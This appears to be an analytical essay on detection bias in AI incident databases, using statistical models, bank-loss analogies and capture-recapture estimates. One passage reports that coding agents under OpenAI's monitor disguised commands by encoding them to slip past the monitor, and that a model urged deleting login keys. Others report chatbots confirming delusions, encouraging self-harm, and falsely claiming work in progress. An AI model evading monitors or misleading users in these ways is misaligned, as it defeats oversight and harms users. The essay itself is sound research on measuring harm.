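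If detection rises with severity across the whole scale, the bias affects more than the average. *Mixture representations and Bayesian nonparametric inference for likelihood ratio ordered distributions* (2021) points out that the ratio of the reported distribution to the true one then rises with severity too. So whatever threshold defines a serious incident, the share of reports above it is at least as large as the share of incidents above it. In the example, 86 per cent of reports are moderate or severe, compared with 10 per cent of incidents.

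The prediction about extreme incidents is easiest to derive for a Pareto distribution, which insurers often use for large losses. The share of events more severe than *s* falls in proportion to *s*^−α, and the density falls in proportion to *s*^−(α+1). A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more extreme events. If the detection probability grows in proportion to *s*^β, multiplying it by the density shows that detected events follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α − β. *How to detect a biased sample using the Renyi divergence measure?* (2026) calls a distribution weighted this way "size-biased" of order β, and Rao's list of standard distributions includes the Pareto case with β = 1.

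With α = 2 and β = 1, for instance, incidents at least 100 times as severe as the mildest make up 0.01% of all incidents but about 1% of reports. An analyst who assumed the reports were representative would overestimate the share of such incidents by a factor of 100.

This rule applies only over the range where the probability of detection grows as a power of severity. That probability cannot exceed 1, so it has to level off, and beyond that point the reported tail falls with the true exponent α again. The reported severities can form a Pareto distribution with no upper limit only if β is smaller than α.

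The three-class example breaks that last condition. With each tenfold increase in severity, incidents become ten times rarer (α = 1) but 20 times more likely to be detected (β ≈ 1.3), so the number of reports doubles. If reports kept doubling, there would be 80 reports of catastrophic incidents that each cause a loss of 1,000 days, but only ten such incidents, which would require a detection probability of 800 per cent. Extrapolating from the severities that a database covers well to catastrophes it has barely recorded can therefore give badly wrong estimates.

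Comparisons between companies can mislead because each company can have its own detection curve. At any one severity, the ratio of two companies' reports equals the ratio of their incidents multiplied by the ratio of their detection probabilities. If two companies have the same number of incidents, but one company's are twice as likely to make the news, that company will seem to have twice as many.

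*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents and what companies disclosed about the risks behind them, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. Its data link more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US financial regulator, except Alphabet. OpenAI has very many users and gets a lot of attention from journalists, so the high count does not show that its products are more harmful than most.

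Even if two companies are equally likely to detect incidents of any given severity, comparing their total reports can mislead when their mixes of severity differ. Suppose the incidents in the example all belong to one company, and a competitor has 5,000 minor, 500 moderate and 200 severe incidents. The competitor has about half as many incidents but 95 reports instead of 70. Comparing the companies one severity level at a time avoids this problem. If detection is instead half as likely in one country as in another at every severity, the number of reports is misleading, but the two countries' mixes of severity are still comparable.

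Without assumptions about detection, analysts can conclude very little. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) suggests using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which cover every possibility for the unreported incidents and widen as the unreported share grows. In the example, 70 of 11,100 incidents are reported, so 99.4 per cent go unreported. Even an analyst who knew the total could conclude from the reports only that between 0.4 and 99.7 per cent of incidents were severe.

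### The number of incidents and the amount of harm

A database that misses nearly all incidents may miss a smaller share of the harm. In the example, the incidents caused 30,000 days of harm in total and the reported ones caused 4,210, so the database covers 0.6 per cent of the incidents but 14 per cent of the harm. The Marseille diaries showed a milder version of this pattern, capturing 41 per cent of the links and about 81 per cent of the contact time.

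The two shares are connected by a simple rule:

share of harm reported = share of incidents reported × (average reported severity / average true severity)

Reported incidents are more severe on average than all incidents, so the reports capture a larger share of total harm than of incidents. To estimate total harm, an analyst can divide each report's severity by its detection probability and add up the results. Using 1 in place of severity gives the estimated number of incidents. In the example, each of the three severity levels accounts for 10,000 of the 30,000 days, so an error in the detection probability for minor incidents affects the harm estimate less than the incident estimate. Halving that probability raises estimated harm by a third but nearly doubles the estimated number of incidents.

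For AI incidents to resemble the Marseille diaries, most of the harm would have to come from severe incidents, and nearly all of those would have to be reported. If severe incidents have a 40 per cent chance of being detected and the rest have a lower chance, the reported share of harm cannot exceed 40 per cent, however severe the worst incidents are. If each severe incident led to 1,000 lost days and 95 per cent of them reached the database, the recorded incidents would account for 79 per cent of the harm. Deaths in crashes involving driverless cars may come close to this, since the police investigate them and journalists take an interest.

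Other kinds of harm consist mostly of small losses. If there were a million minor incidents in the example instead of 10,000, each still causing the loss of a day, the incidents in the database would account for only 0.5 per cent of the harm. Even if all 100 severe incidents were reported, the share would rise only to 1.1 per cent, because nearly all the harm would come from minor incidents.

Harm spread thinly over many people can reverse the usual bias. Suppose that, in addition to the original 11,100 incidents, there are 20 in which a faulty screening system makes 50,000 people lose one day each. Nobody reports these incidents, because no single person has lost enough to investigate. The total harm is now 1,030,000 days, and the database contains 0.4 per cent of that harm but 0.6 per cent of the incidents. The average harm per reported incident is still 60 days, but the true average is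 now 93. As with the skulls, the largest cases are missing from the data. It is debatable whether 50,000 people each losing one day is as bad as 500 people each losing 100 days, and a severity scale that counted only the worst harm to any one person would give a different answer.

Two studies suggest that such cases are common. Mengesha and colleagues expect news-based databases to have too many sudden, dramatic events and too few chronic or diffuse ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analysed 1,331 AI incidents involving children, makes a similar point about emotional dependence on chatbots and subtle persuasion, which build up slowly and rarely lead to a single reportable event. Both are judgements based on how the data are collected, since neither study measured the missing harm.

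When diffuse harm does enter a database, it may be because an organisation has added it up. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged American users' thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. It found two matching entries for 2024, both about individual suicides. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 such conversations. Six of the 12 were about individual people, three were about safety tests, and three were broader accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users and another on a warning from the American Psychological Association. Nearly all of the estimated conversations must therefore come from the three broader accounts.

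## Do AI incident databases show the gaps this model predicts?

Self-harm involving chatbots is one of the few topics where the prediction can be checked, because Mengesha and colleagues both counted the database entries and estimated the number of harmful conversations. They estimated about 4 million such conversations in 2025, up from 2.4 million in 2024. The AIID had 12 matching entries for 2025, and only six of them were about individual people.

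The OECD's monitor (AIM) returned far more matches, 77, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. AIM groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so news of a lawsuit can create a second entry for a death that the press covered months earlier. The AIID had twice as many individual cases as AIM, although AIM holds about six times as many incidents overall.

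### Where the 4 million comes from

Mengesha and colleagues found no complete count of these conversations, so they built an estimate from public figures:

1. They estimated how many Americans use chatbots each week. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and 850 million in December, about 18 per cent of them in the US. The researchers scaled these figures up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic, and arrived at about 243 million weekly American users by December.
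2. They estimated how many conversations concern suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 per cent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Out of 243 million users, that is about 365,000 a week.
3. They estimated how many of those conversations go badly. Based on OpenAI's test scores, they assumed that 60 per cent had an undesired response until July 2025. They lowered this to 20 per cent for August and September, after OpenAI released GPT-5, and to 8 per cent from October, after it updated the model.

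The table repeats the calculation, assuming that weekly American users rose steadily from 72 million in January to 243 million in December and that each affected user had one such conversation a week.

| 2025 | Conversations about suicide | Share with an undesired response | Undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to July | 5.4 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
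| October to December | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| Whole year | 12.3 million | 33% | 4.1 million |

The shares in the third column are probably much too high. They come from tests on conversations that OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". In its automated tests, the August version of GPT-5 scored 77 per cent and the October version 91 per cent, close to the 80 and 92 per cent that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. About four-fifths of the total depends on the 60 per cent figure for the older model, which has the weakest basis because OpenAI compared that model with GPT-5 mainly in relative terms. If chatbots failed a tenth as often in ordinary conversations as in these tests, the total would be about 410,000.

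OpenAI also counts a response as undesired if it falls short of any part of the company's guidelines, so a response can be undesired even if it discourages suicide. The figure of 243 million weekly users is high for a country with about 249 million adults online, and it probably counts people who use several chatbots more than once.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. Someone who discusses suicide with a chatbot every evening counts only once a week, and the 0.15 per cent figure leaves out people who only hint at their intentions. Companion apps such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users, may also respond worse than ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues allow for a twofold error in either direction, which seems too narrow given how OpenAI chose its test conversations.

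### Why 12 out of 4 million is not a detection rate

Dividing 12 by 4 million gives three in a million, but the 12 entries describe people, safety tests and general warnings, while the 4 million is an estimate of conversations. One person who died may have had hundreds of conversations with a chatbot. Most people who received a bad response probably did nothing that an editor would recognise as harm, and the AIID's rules would exclude them even if they wrote in. Calculating a detection rate would require the number of Americans who were harmed after such a conversation, which Mengesha and colleagues did not estimate.

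The comparison still makes a large undercount likely. If the AIID's six individual cases were a complete list, only about one in 670,000 of the 4 million conversations would have led to a harm worth recording. With the lower total of 410,000 conversations, the rate would be about one in 68,000. Both rates seem implausibly low for conversations in which a suicidal person got a bad response.

Most of the individual cases in the databases are also severe, as the model predicts. AIM's three cases involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm, and the AIID's six ranged from suicidal thoughts to suicide. However, the researchers searched AIM only for entries involving death, physical injury or psychological harm, which would have excluded many milder cases even if AIM had contained them.

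### Fraud complaints and crash reports

Official records provide a fuller count of some other harms. The AIID had 21 entries for 2025 about investment scams that used deepfakes (AI-generated video, images or voices). That year, the FBI received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI, with losses of $632 million. The FBI's count is also incomplete. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which about 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. At that rate, 4,400 complaints would represent about 92,000 victims.

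That correction is doubtful because the average loss per complaint was about $144,000. People who lose that much are probably more likely to complain than victims of ordinary consumer fraud. If so, 92,000 is too high for losses of that size. The number of victims who lost a few hundred dollars is almost entirely unknown.

The 21 entries can't be divided by the 4,400 complaints either, because one entry may describe a scam with thousands of victims. Using a language model, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the incidents in those 21 entries affected between 23 and 970,166 people.

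The units match better for driverless cars, since most entries and official reports each describe one event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025. The US road safety regulator, which requires companies to report crashes, recorded 537 in 2024. Even if all 75 AIID incidents had been American crashes in 2024, they would have been only 14 per cent of the regulator's total.

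Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The regulator collects reports of any qualifying crash in which the automated system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, even if another driver ran into a stationary taxi. The AIID's editors would leave out a crash that would have happened in much the same way with a human at the wheel. Some crashes in the regulator's data also have more than one report.

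Late reporting explains another part of the shortfall. Abraham and colleagues found an average reporting delay of 170 days for the driverless-car incidents, so a count made soon after a year ends will miss some incidents that are added later. But that delay is too short to account for most of a shortfall this large.

Most of the regulator's reports concern property damage rather than injuries. Abraham and colleagues warn that the AIID underrepresents minor events and overrepresents high-profile ones. This fits the model, but they present it as a caveat about media reports, not as a measured result.

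### OpenAI's monitor and its employees

The closest AI equivalent to comparing sensors with diaries comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 described how it monitors the AI agents that write code for its staff. A second AI model reads almost every session, including the agent's reasoning and the commands it ran, and grades any misbehaviour by severity. People review the more serious cases. Employees can also report problems themselves, so the same sessions have both an automatic record and one that depends on somebody noticing a problem.

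According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged everything employees had reported, as well as cases they had not. In tens of millions of sessions, it raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If there were at least 20 million sessions, moderate alerts occurred in at most one session in 20,000. By the same 95 per cent limit for a count of zero as before, top-level alerts probably occurred in fewer than one session in 5 million.

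Some of the misbehaviour would have been hard for a person to spot. For example, agents disguised commands by encoding them, which could get the commands past a monitor. In another case, what was probably an automated script asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model eventually began telling its "user" to delete a folder of login keys. An employee could not have reported this if no human was reading the conversation.

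This supports the prediction that voluntary reports miss incidents, and differences in coverage can't explain the gap because both records covered the same sessions. It doesn't show how many incidents employees missed at each severity, which would require comparing the grades of the alerts that employees also reported with the grades of the rest. The monitor may miss incidents too, just as the Marseille sensors missed contacts that were recorded in the diaries. OpenAI's employees found nothing that the monitor had missed, but they would probably also overlook misbehaviour too subtle for the monitor to detect.

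Staff at an AI company, like the scientists at the epidemiology conference, would also probably report incidents at a much higher rate than the general public. They know what an agent should be doing and whom to tell when it does something else.

### How severe are the incidents in the database?

The model predicts that reported incidents will be more severe on average than all incidents. Most AIID entries seem to be mild, based on MIT's ratings. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses ratings of 1,498 incidents from June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of them (78 per cent) were rated 1 (negligible) and only ten were rated 5 (catastrophic).

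But most AI incidents have little to do with money. MIT's tracker rates each incident for ten kinds of harm, so even a very serious incident has low ratings for most of them. One entry about harm to aircraft passengers and crew has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for malicious content. A fairer summary would use each incident's highest rating.

Even that summary couldn't test the prediction by itself, because the prediction is about the difference between reported incidents and all incidents, and MIT has ratings only for the reported ones. If half of the entries were severe, the true share of severe incidents could still be 40 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

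The scale is also coarse at the bottom, where detection probably varies most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of experts, used a five-level scale adapted from the same sources as MIT's. Its second level, "minor", includes severe injuries as long as nobody dies, and financial losses of up to $1 million. In the made-up pharmacy example, the customer who spent two weeks in intensive care would therefore count as minor, only one level above the customer who felt sick for an afternoon, even though the first case was more than 600 times as likely to reach a database. The contact studies' under-five-minutes category hides a similar difference, since very brief contacts were the ones people mostly left out.

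MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* says that nobody has yet completed a systematic validation of the language model's ratings. Another page from the initiative says the model's ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts' ratings agree with each other, and that an article on the subject will follow.

### What conversation logs contain

A chatbot company can look for harm in its logs without waiting for anyone to report it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that Claude would distort users' beliefs, that users would let it make their moral judgements, and that users would let it make their personal decisions. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable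 model rated the rest. For example, the risk to a user's beliefs was mild if Claude failed to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if it confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

The figures below convert the rates that Anthropic published into cases per 100,000 conversations.

| Risk | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases as a share of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1,670 | 410 | 77 | 3.6% |
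| Moral judgements left to Claude | 1,430 | 480 | 48 | 2.4% |
| Decisions left to Claude | 2,130 | 880 | 17 | 0.6% |

Mild cases outnumber severe ones by at least 20 to one for each risk, and by more than 100 to one for decisions. If harm from chatbots follows the same pattern, a database of mainly severe cases would be very misleading. But these ratings measure only the potential for harm, so the table can't be taken as the true severity distribution of AI incidents.

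The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, or about 720 in the sample, and for distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, or about 270. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so. Only 42 of the 1,498 AIID incidents in the MIT data are in the human-computer interaction category, which includes over-reliance on chatbots. Those 42 cover every company over many years, whereas the 720 come from one chatbot in one week. Some of the 720 may involve the same person or too little harm to count as an incident, but the number would have to be far smaller for the database to look complete.

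The severe rates are sensitive to mistakes by the model that rates the conversations. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe rating for distorted beliefs. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95 per cent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a weak check on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

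Logs also contain less dramatic failures. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had AI models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models. One user waited hours for work that ChatGPT had falsely promised to do in the background, and another lost all the data in a spreadsheet after running a macro ChatGPT had written. Some users did not seem to notice that anything had gone wrong. Few people would contact a journalist about such failures, but we can't tell from examples alone how common they are.

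### When worse harm attracts fewer complaints

The model's predictions about severity assume that people are more likely to report worse harm. Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or down, which also sends it to Anthropic, so their ratings are a simple form of voluntary reporting. Anthropic found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values on Claude's advice. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still rated their conversations favourably.

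This challenges the assumption that more severe incidents are always more likely to be detected. Somebody with a mild misconception may discover the error and complain, but somebody with a full-blown delusion may be grateful to the chatbot for confirming it. The case might come to light only when a relative or doctor steps in. For this kind of harm, the probability of detection could fall as severity rises, then climb steeply once other people can see the consequences. Positive user ratings are very different from newspaper reports, so they can't show what happens in the incident databases, but they do make it risky to assume the same detection curve for every kind of harm.

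### How to measure a detection curve

The model's best-supported prediction is that databases undercount incidents. The undercount appears in every comparison and is too large for definitions and delays to explain. The prediction that databases overstate average severity is plausible but unconfirmed, because the grave cases in the databases and the mostly mild ones in Anthropic's logs are different events, scored on different severity scales. The prediction about extreme incidents is untested, because testing it requires fuller counts of both ordinary and catastrophic incidents of the same kind. Testing the model's predictions about comparisons between companies would require logs from at least two companies that define and grade harm in the same way.

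To measure a detection curve, researchers have to check which incidents in a fuller record also appear in a database. Driverless cars are probably the easiest place to start. Researchers could take a year of crashes from the regulator's files, remove any outside the AIID's definition, and group the rest by whether they caused damage, injury or death. The share of each group with an AIID entry would give three points on the curve. That curve would apply only to cars. It might overstate detection even for other machines, because journalists can find car crashes by reading the regulator's files.

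For chatbots, a company could draw a random sample of conversations, grade the harm from the logs alone, and then check which cases had led to a complaint, a news article or a database entry. The sample would have to be very large. Anthropic's 1.5 million conversations included about 25,000 with a mild risk of distorted beliefs. If one mild case in 2,000 reached a database, as in the pharmacy example, the researchers would find about 12 of them in the database, but at a rate of one in 100,000 they would probably find none.

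Privacy is another obstacle. Sharma and colleagues protected users by working with automated ratings and summaries of groups of similar conversations, but checking whether a particular user later complained requires identifying that user. Researchers could get around this by copying the contact studies. Volunteers would share their chatbot logs for a month and keep a diary of anything that went wrong, and the researchers would check which problems in the logs also appeared in the diaries. This would measure how often people notice a problem and connect it with the chatbot, but not how often a journalist or editor would then take it up.

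## Can the reports alone show how many incidents are missing?

For most kinds of AI incident, nobody has a fuller count, so estimating the missing incidents from the reports alone would be very useful. Statisticians have two main ways to attempt this. They can assume general shapes for the severity distribution and the detection curve, then look for the pair that best fits the reports. Or they can compare two lists of incidents and estimate the total from how many appear in both. Economists have tried the first method on bank losses, and the Marseille diaries allow a test of the second.

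### Fitting curves to bank losses

Bank regulators use the term "operational losses" for money lost through fraud, clerical mistakes, lawsuits and computer failures. In the early 2000s regulators were planning to make banks hold capital against these losses, but most banks had too few large ones on record to estimate the risk. Data companies therefore compiled records of losses from news reports and court filings. Like AI incident databases, these collections overrepresent severe cases, because a newspaper is more likely to cover a loss of $500 million than one of $2 million.

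At the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, analysed two of these collections, both limited to losses above $1 million. They assumed that the true losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, and that the chance of a loss of size *s* being reported follows an S-shaped curve:

π(*s*) = 1 / (1 + (*s*₀/*s*)^β)

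*s*₀ is the loss with a 50% chance of being reported, and β sets how quickly the chance rises with size. For losses well below *s*₀, that chance grows roughly as *s*^β. A computer then finds the values of α, β and *s*₀ that make the recorded losses most probable.

In both collections, α was about 1.5, β about 0.8 and *s*₀ $86 million. With these values, a $5 million loss has about a 10 per cent chance of being reported and a $500 million loss about 80 per cent. One in 100 recorded losses exceeded $300 million, but the model estimates that one in 100 of all losses above $1 million exceeded only about $20 million. The average detection probability across the fitted losses is about 5 per cent, which implies that about 19 losses occurred for each one recorded.

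Both companies used similar news sources and could easily have missed the same losses, so the close agreement between their collections is only limited reassurance. The economists asked banks how often losses occur instead of estimating this from the press data, and concluded that a large international bank typically has 50 to 80 losses above $1 million a year.

The economists could not determine why reported losses were larger in trading than in retail banking. In one collection, one in 20 reported trading losses exceeded $334 million, compared with $52 million for retail banking. The press could be less likely to report a trading loss than a retail loss of the same size. If true losses have the same distribution in both businesses, a trading loss has to reach $198 million to have an even chance of being reported, while a retail loss has to reach only $43 million. Trading losses could also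 be larger. If both businesses have the same detection curve, one in 100 of all trading losses exceeds about $30 million, compared with $14 million for retail banking. The economists' tests could not reject either explanation. Anyone comparing the reported incidents of two AI companies would face the same problem.

Yashchin's estimated total for company losses rose from 250 to 1,125 when he changed the detection curve. He also separately analyzed losses above 1.2 million Deutschmarks (DM). His data contained 163 of these, and the table compares four estimates of how many actually occurred. The first two come from applying his models of all losses to this range.

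| Losses used in the model | How he set the detection curve | Loss with an even chance of detection | Estimated number above DM 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Fitted to the data | DM 6,500 | about 160 |
| All | Chosen as plausible | DM 1.2 million | about 210 |
| Above DM 1.2 million | Fitted to the data | DM 370 million | 8,150 |
| Above DM 1.2 million | Chosen as plausible | DM 24 million | 543 |

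Yashchin reports no test that rules out any of these models. He rejected both fitted curves because he didn't believe them. One implied that the collection included almost every loss above DM 30,000, and the other that losses of hundreds of millions often went unnoticed. He chose his preferred curves by judgement, so the totals also depend largely on his judgement.

Real losses also don't follow smooth curves. Thirteen entries in his data are for exactly DM 18,497, or $10,000, and he points out that a small fine is much more likely to be $10,000 than $9,000.

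### Why different explanations fit equally well

These difficulties follow from the formula for reported severities, *g*(*s*) = π(*s*) *f*(*s*) / π̄. The reports show only *g*, which depends on the product of the detection curve π and the true severity distribution *f*. An analyst can divide *g* by almost any detection curve and rescale to get a severity distribution that, combined with that curve, reproduces the reports exactly. Statisticians call a quantity **non-identifiable** when even unlimited data of the same kind could not determine it.

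Suppose a database has 100 reports with severities from 1 to 1,000 that follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.0. The reported exponent is α − β, where α describes true severities and β describes detection, so this pattern could result from α = 1.5 and β = 0.5 or from α = 1.2 and β = 0.2. In the table, detection is assumed to become certain at a severity of 1,000.

| True exponent α | Detection exponent β | Chance of detecting the mildest incidents | Incidents behind the 100 reports |
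|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 25% | 330 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 2,110 |

A million reports would measure the exponent of 1.0 very precisely, but they would fit all three rows just as well.

The Boston model gives a definite answer because its detection curve levels off. The reported losses follow an exponent of about α − β where detection is rising and α where it is nearly flat, so the point where the exponent changes identifies *s*₀. This works only if the true losses follow a single exponent, which the model assumes by using a Pareto distribution.

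The model also assumes that detection reaches 100 per cent for the largest losses. But de Fontnouvelle and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can keep a large loss quiet through a confidential settlement. If only 40 per cent of the largest losses became public, and the chance of smaller losses becoming public fell in proportion, the reports would have the same mix of sizes, but the true total would be two and a half times the model's estimate.

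Even knowing the detection curve exactly would not always be enough to estimate how many incidents are missing. In *A Note on the Estimation of the Frequency and Severity Distribution*, Chernobai, Menn and colleagues (2004) study databases that record every loss above a threshold and none below it. They show how to estimate the number of smaller losses, but only by assuming a shape for the whole distribution of loss sizes. They use the lognormal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which banking regulators had suggested.

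The choice of distribution can determine the estimated number of incidents. If a database contains 100 losses above $1 million, ten of them above $10 million, both a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 and a lognormal with a median of about $134,000 fit these figures. The Pareto predicts 33 losses above $3 million and the lognormal 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But if the Pareto holds down to $10,000, there were 10,000 losses above that amount, whereas the lognormal implies only about 630 losses of any size.

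Later work on bank losses uses information from outside the press reports. *Using Weighted Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (Afonso and Corte Real, 2016) says that recorded loss amounts are typically biased in every database, and bases its correction on assumptions about companies' internal procedures. *Combining underreported internal and external data for operational risk measurement* (Guillen, Gustafsson and Nielsen) combines a company's own records with external ones and adds an estimated curve for under-reporting.

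AI incidents would be even harder to model this way, because their severity is rarely measured in money. With MIT's five-level ratings, the reports provide only four independent numbers, because the shares at the five levels must add up to 100%. The Boston model has three adjustable parameters, so only one number would be left for detecting a bad fit.

### Using a range instead of a single total

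An analyst who can't determine the detection curve may still be able to put limits on it. If every incident has a detection probability between *a* and *b*, then *n* reports imply between *n*/*b* and *n*/*a* incidents, ignoring chance. In the earlier example with 70 reports, detection ranged from 0.1 per cent for minor incidents to 40 per cent for severe ones. Knowing only those two limits, an analyst would estimate between 175 and 70,000 incidents. That range includes the true number, 11,100, but is too wide to be much use.

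Separate limits on the detection probability at each severity level are much more useful. If the analyst knows each of the three probabilities to within a factor of two, the ten minor reports imply 5,000 to 20,000 incidents, the 20 moderate ones 500 to 2,000, and the 40 severe ones 50 to 200. The total is then between 5,550 and 22,200. Chance variation in the number of reports widens the range for minor incidents alone to about 2,400 to 36,800.

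The analyst can also assume that minor incidents are no easier to detect than moderate ones, without assuming a particular curve. If moderate incidents have a detection probability of 2 per cent, ten reports of minor incidents imply at least 500 minor incidents. The assumption gives no upper limit, because the detection probability for minor incidents could be arbitrarily close to zero.

Mengesha and colleagues treat the number of recorded harms as a firm lower limit, which is the same as setting *b* to 1. When they have to rely on experts' guesses, they recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. By that standard, the range of 175 to 70,000 is too wide to use, while 5,550 to 22,200 is acceptable. But the narrower range requires some knowledge of detection at each level, which the 70 reports don't provide.

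### Estimating the total from two lists

Comparing two lists is appealing because it seems to measure detection directly. Suppose list A has *n*₁ incidents, list B has *n*₂, and *m* incidents appear in both. List B found a fraction *m*/*n*₁ of the incidents in list A. If it found the same fraction of all *N* incidents, then *n*₂/*N* = *m*/*n*₁, which rearranges to

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

For example, if list A has 200 incidents, list B has 150, and 50 appear in both, list B found a quarter of list A's incidents. Its 150 incidents should then be a quarter of the total, which puts the total at 600. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish from one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

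The formula requires that being in list A makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be in list B. If that holds, the two lists can differ greatly in size, and both can miss most incidents.

The Marseille diaries provide a good test, since two students could report each contact and the sensors give something close to the right answer. Among the 109 students with both kinds of record, Mastrandrea and colleagues found 129 contacts that both students had reported and 158 that only one had. If each student reports a contact with probability *P*, independently of the other, then among *N* contacts we should expect *NP*² reported by both and 2*NP*(1 − *P*) reported by one. Solving these gives

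*P* = 129 / (129 + 158/2) = 0.62

and a total of 129/0.62², or about 335 contacts.

The sensors recorded 488 contacts, including 286 that neither student reported. The overlap method added only 48 contacts to the 287 in the diaries.

Some of the diary contacts had no sensor record, so a fairer test leaves them out. Of the 202 diary contacts that the sensors confirmed, 102 were reported by both students involved and 100 by only one of them. The overlap estimate from these figures is about 227, less than half the 488 contacts that the sensors found.

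The method fails here because the two diaries agree too often. On average, a student reported 31 per cent of their sensor-recorded contacts. If students had reported independently, both would have reported about 47 of the 488 contacts, but both reported 102. Both people can easily remember a long conversation and easily forget a brief exchange in a corridor. Because agreement is high, the formula implies that the students remembered most of their contacts.

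Estimating the total separately for each length of contact barely raises it. Mastrandrea and colleagues calculated reporting probabilities of 40 per cent for contacts of up to 5 minutes, 54 per cent for 5 to 15 minutes, 61 per cent for 15 minutes to an hour, and 72 per cent for longer ones. Applying the formula to each group and adding the results gives about 350 contacts. The groups are based on the durations students wrote down, which were often far too long, so many short but memorable contacts ended up in the longest group, and forgotten contacts were not in any group.

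### When both lists find the same kind of incident

The size of this error can be calculated. Let *p* be an incident's chance of being in list A and *q* its chance of being in list B, with averages *p̄* and *q̄*. Even if the lists are independent for any particular incident, the overlap method gives, on average and for large lists, roughly

estimated total = *N* / (1 + Cov(*p*, *q*) / (*p̄* *q̄*))

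The covariance is positive when incidents that are more likely to appear on one list are also more likely to appear on the other. The estimate is then too low, and the error grows as the chance of detection varies more between incidents. If the lists tend to cover different kinds of incidents, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. In the extreme case, a list of American incidents and a list of European ones would have no overlap, and the formula would divide by zero.

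The probability of detection probably varies far more among AI incidents than among contacts at a school. Suppose two independent databases each detect incidents with the probabilities from the earlier example.

| Severity | True number | Expected in each database | Expected in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Moderate | 1,000 | 20 | 0.4 |
| Severe | 100 | 40 | 16 |
| All | 11,100 | 70 | 16.4 |

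The formula gives 70 × 70 / 16.4, or about 300 incidents, when there are actually 11,100. Nearly all the overlap comes from severe incidents, so the formula effectively treats every incident as almost as easy to find as those. The estimate is still better than a simple count, because the two databases together contain only about 124 different incidents. An analyst who is confident that both databases favour the same incidents can use the overlap estimate as a rough lower limit.

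Splitting the incidents by severity gives the correct estimate for severe incidents, 40 × 40 / 16 = 100. It works less well for moderate incidents, because in about two years out of three the databases would share none of them and the formula would require dividing by zero. If they shared one, the estimate would be 400, less than half the true number.

The method does not work for minor incidents. The databases would share one about once a century, and in that year the formula would probably estimate around 100 incidents, when the true number is 10,000. Statisticians often avoid the division by zero by adding 1 to each of the three counts and subtracting 1 from the result. With ten minor incidents in each database and none in both, this gives 11 × 11 / 1 − 1 = 120, which is too low by a factor of more than 80 even though it looks reasonable. The analyst would need a thousand years of data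 to expect even ten shared minor incidents.

The severity levels also have to be narrow enough that incidents within each level are about equally easy to find. If the levels are as broad as those in the five-level scales described earlier, an estimate for a single level could have the same bias as an estimate for all incidents together.

### What the AIID and AIM have in common

The AIID and AIM are far from independent, because both rely mainly on the news. This creates a further problem, even among incidents of equal severity. Suppose an incident gets into the news with probability *c*, and the two databases then pick it up independently with probabilities *u*₁ and *u*₂. The databases contain *Ncu*₁ and *Ncu*₂ incidents on average, and they share *Ncu*₁*u*₂. Putting these into the formula gives

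*Ncu*₁ × *Ncu*₂ / *Ncu*₁*u*₂ = *Nc*

This is the number of incidents in the news. Incidents that never became news do not affect the calculation, however many there are.

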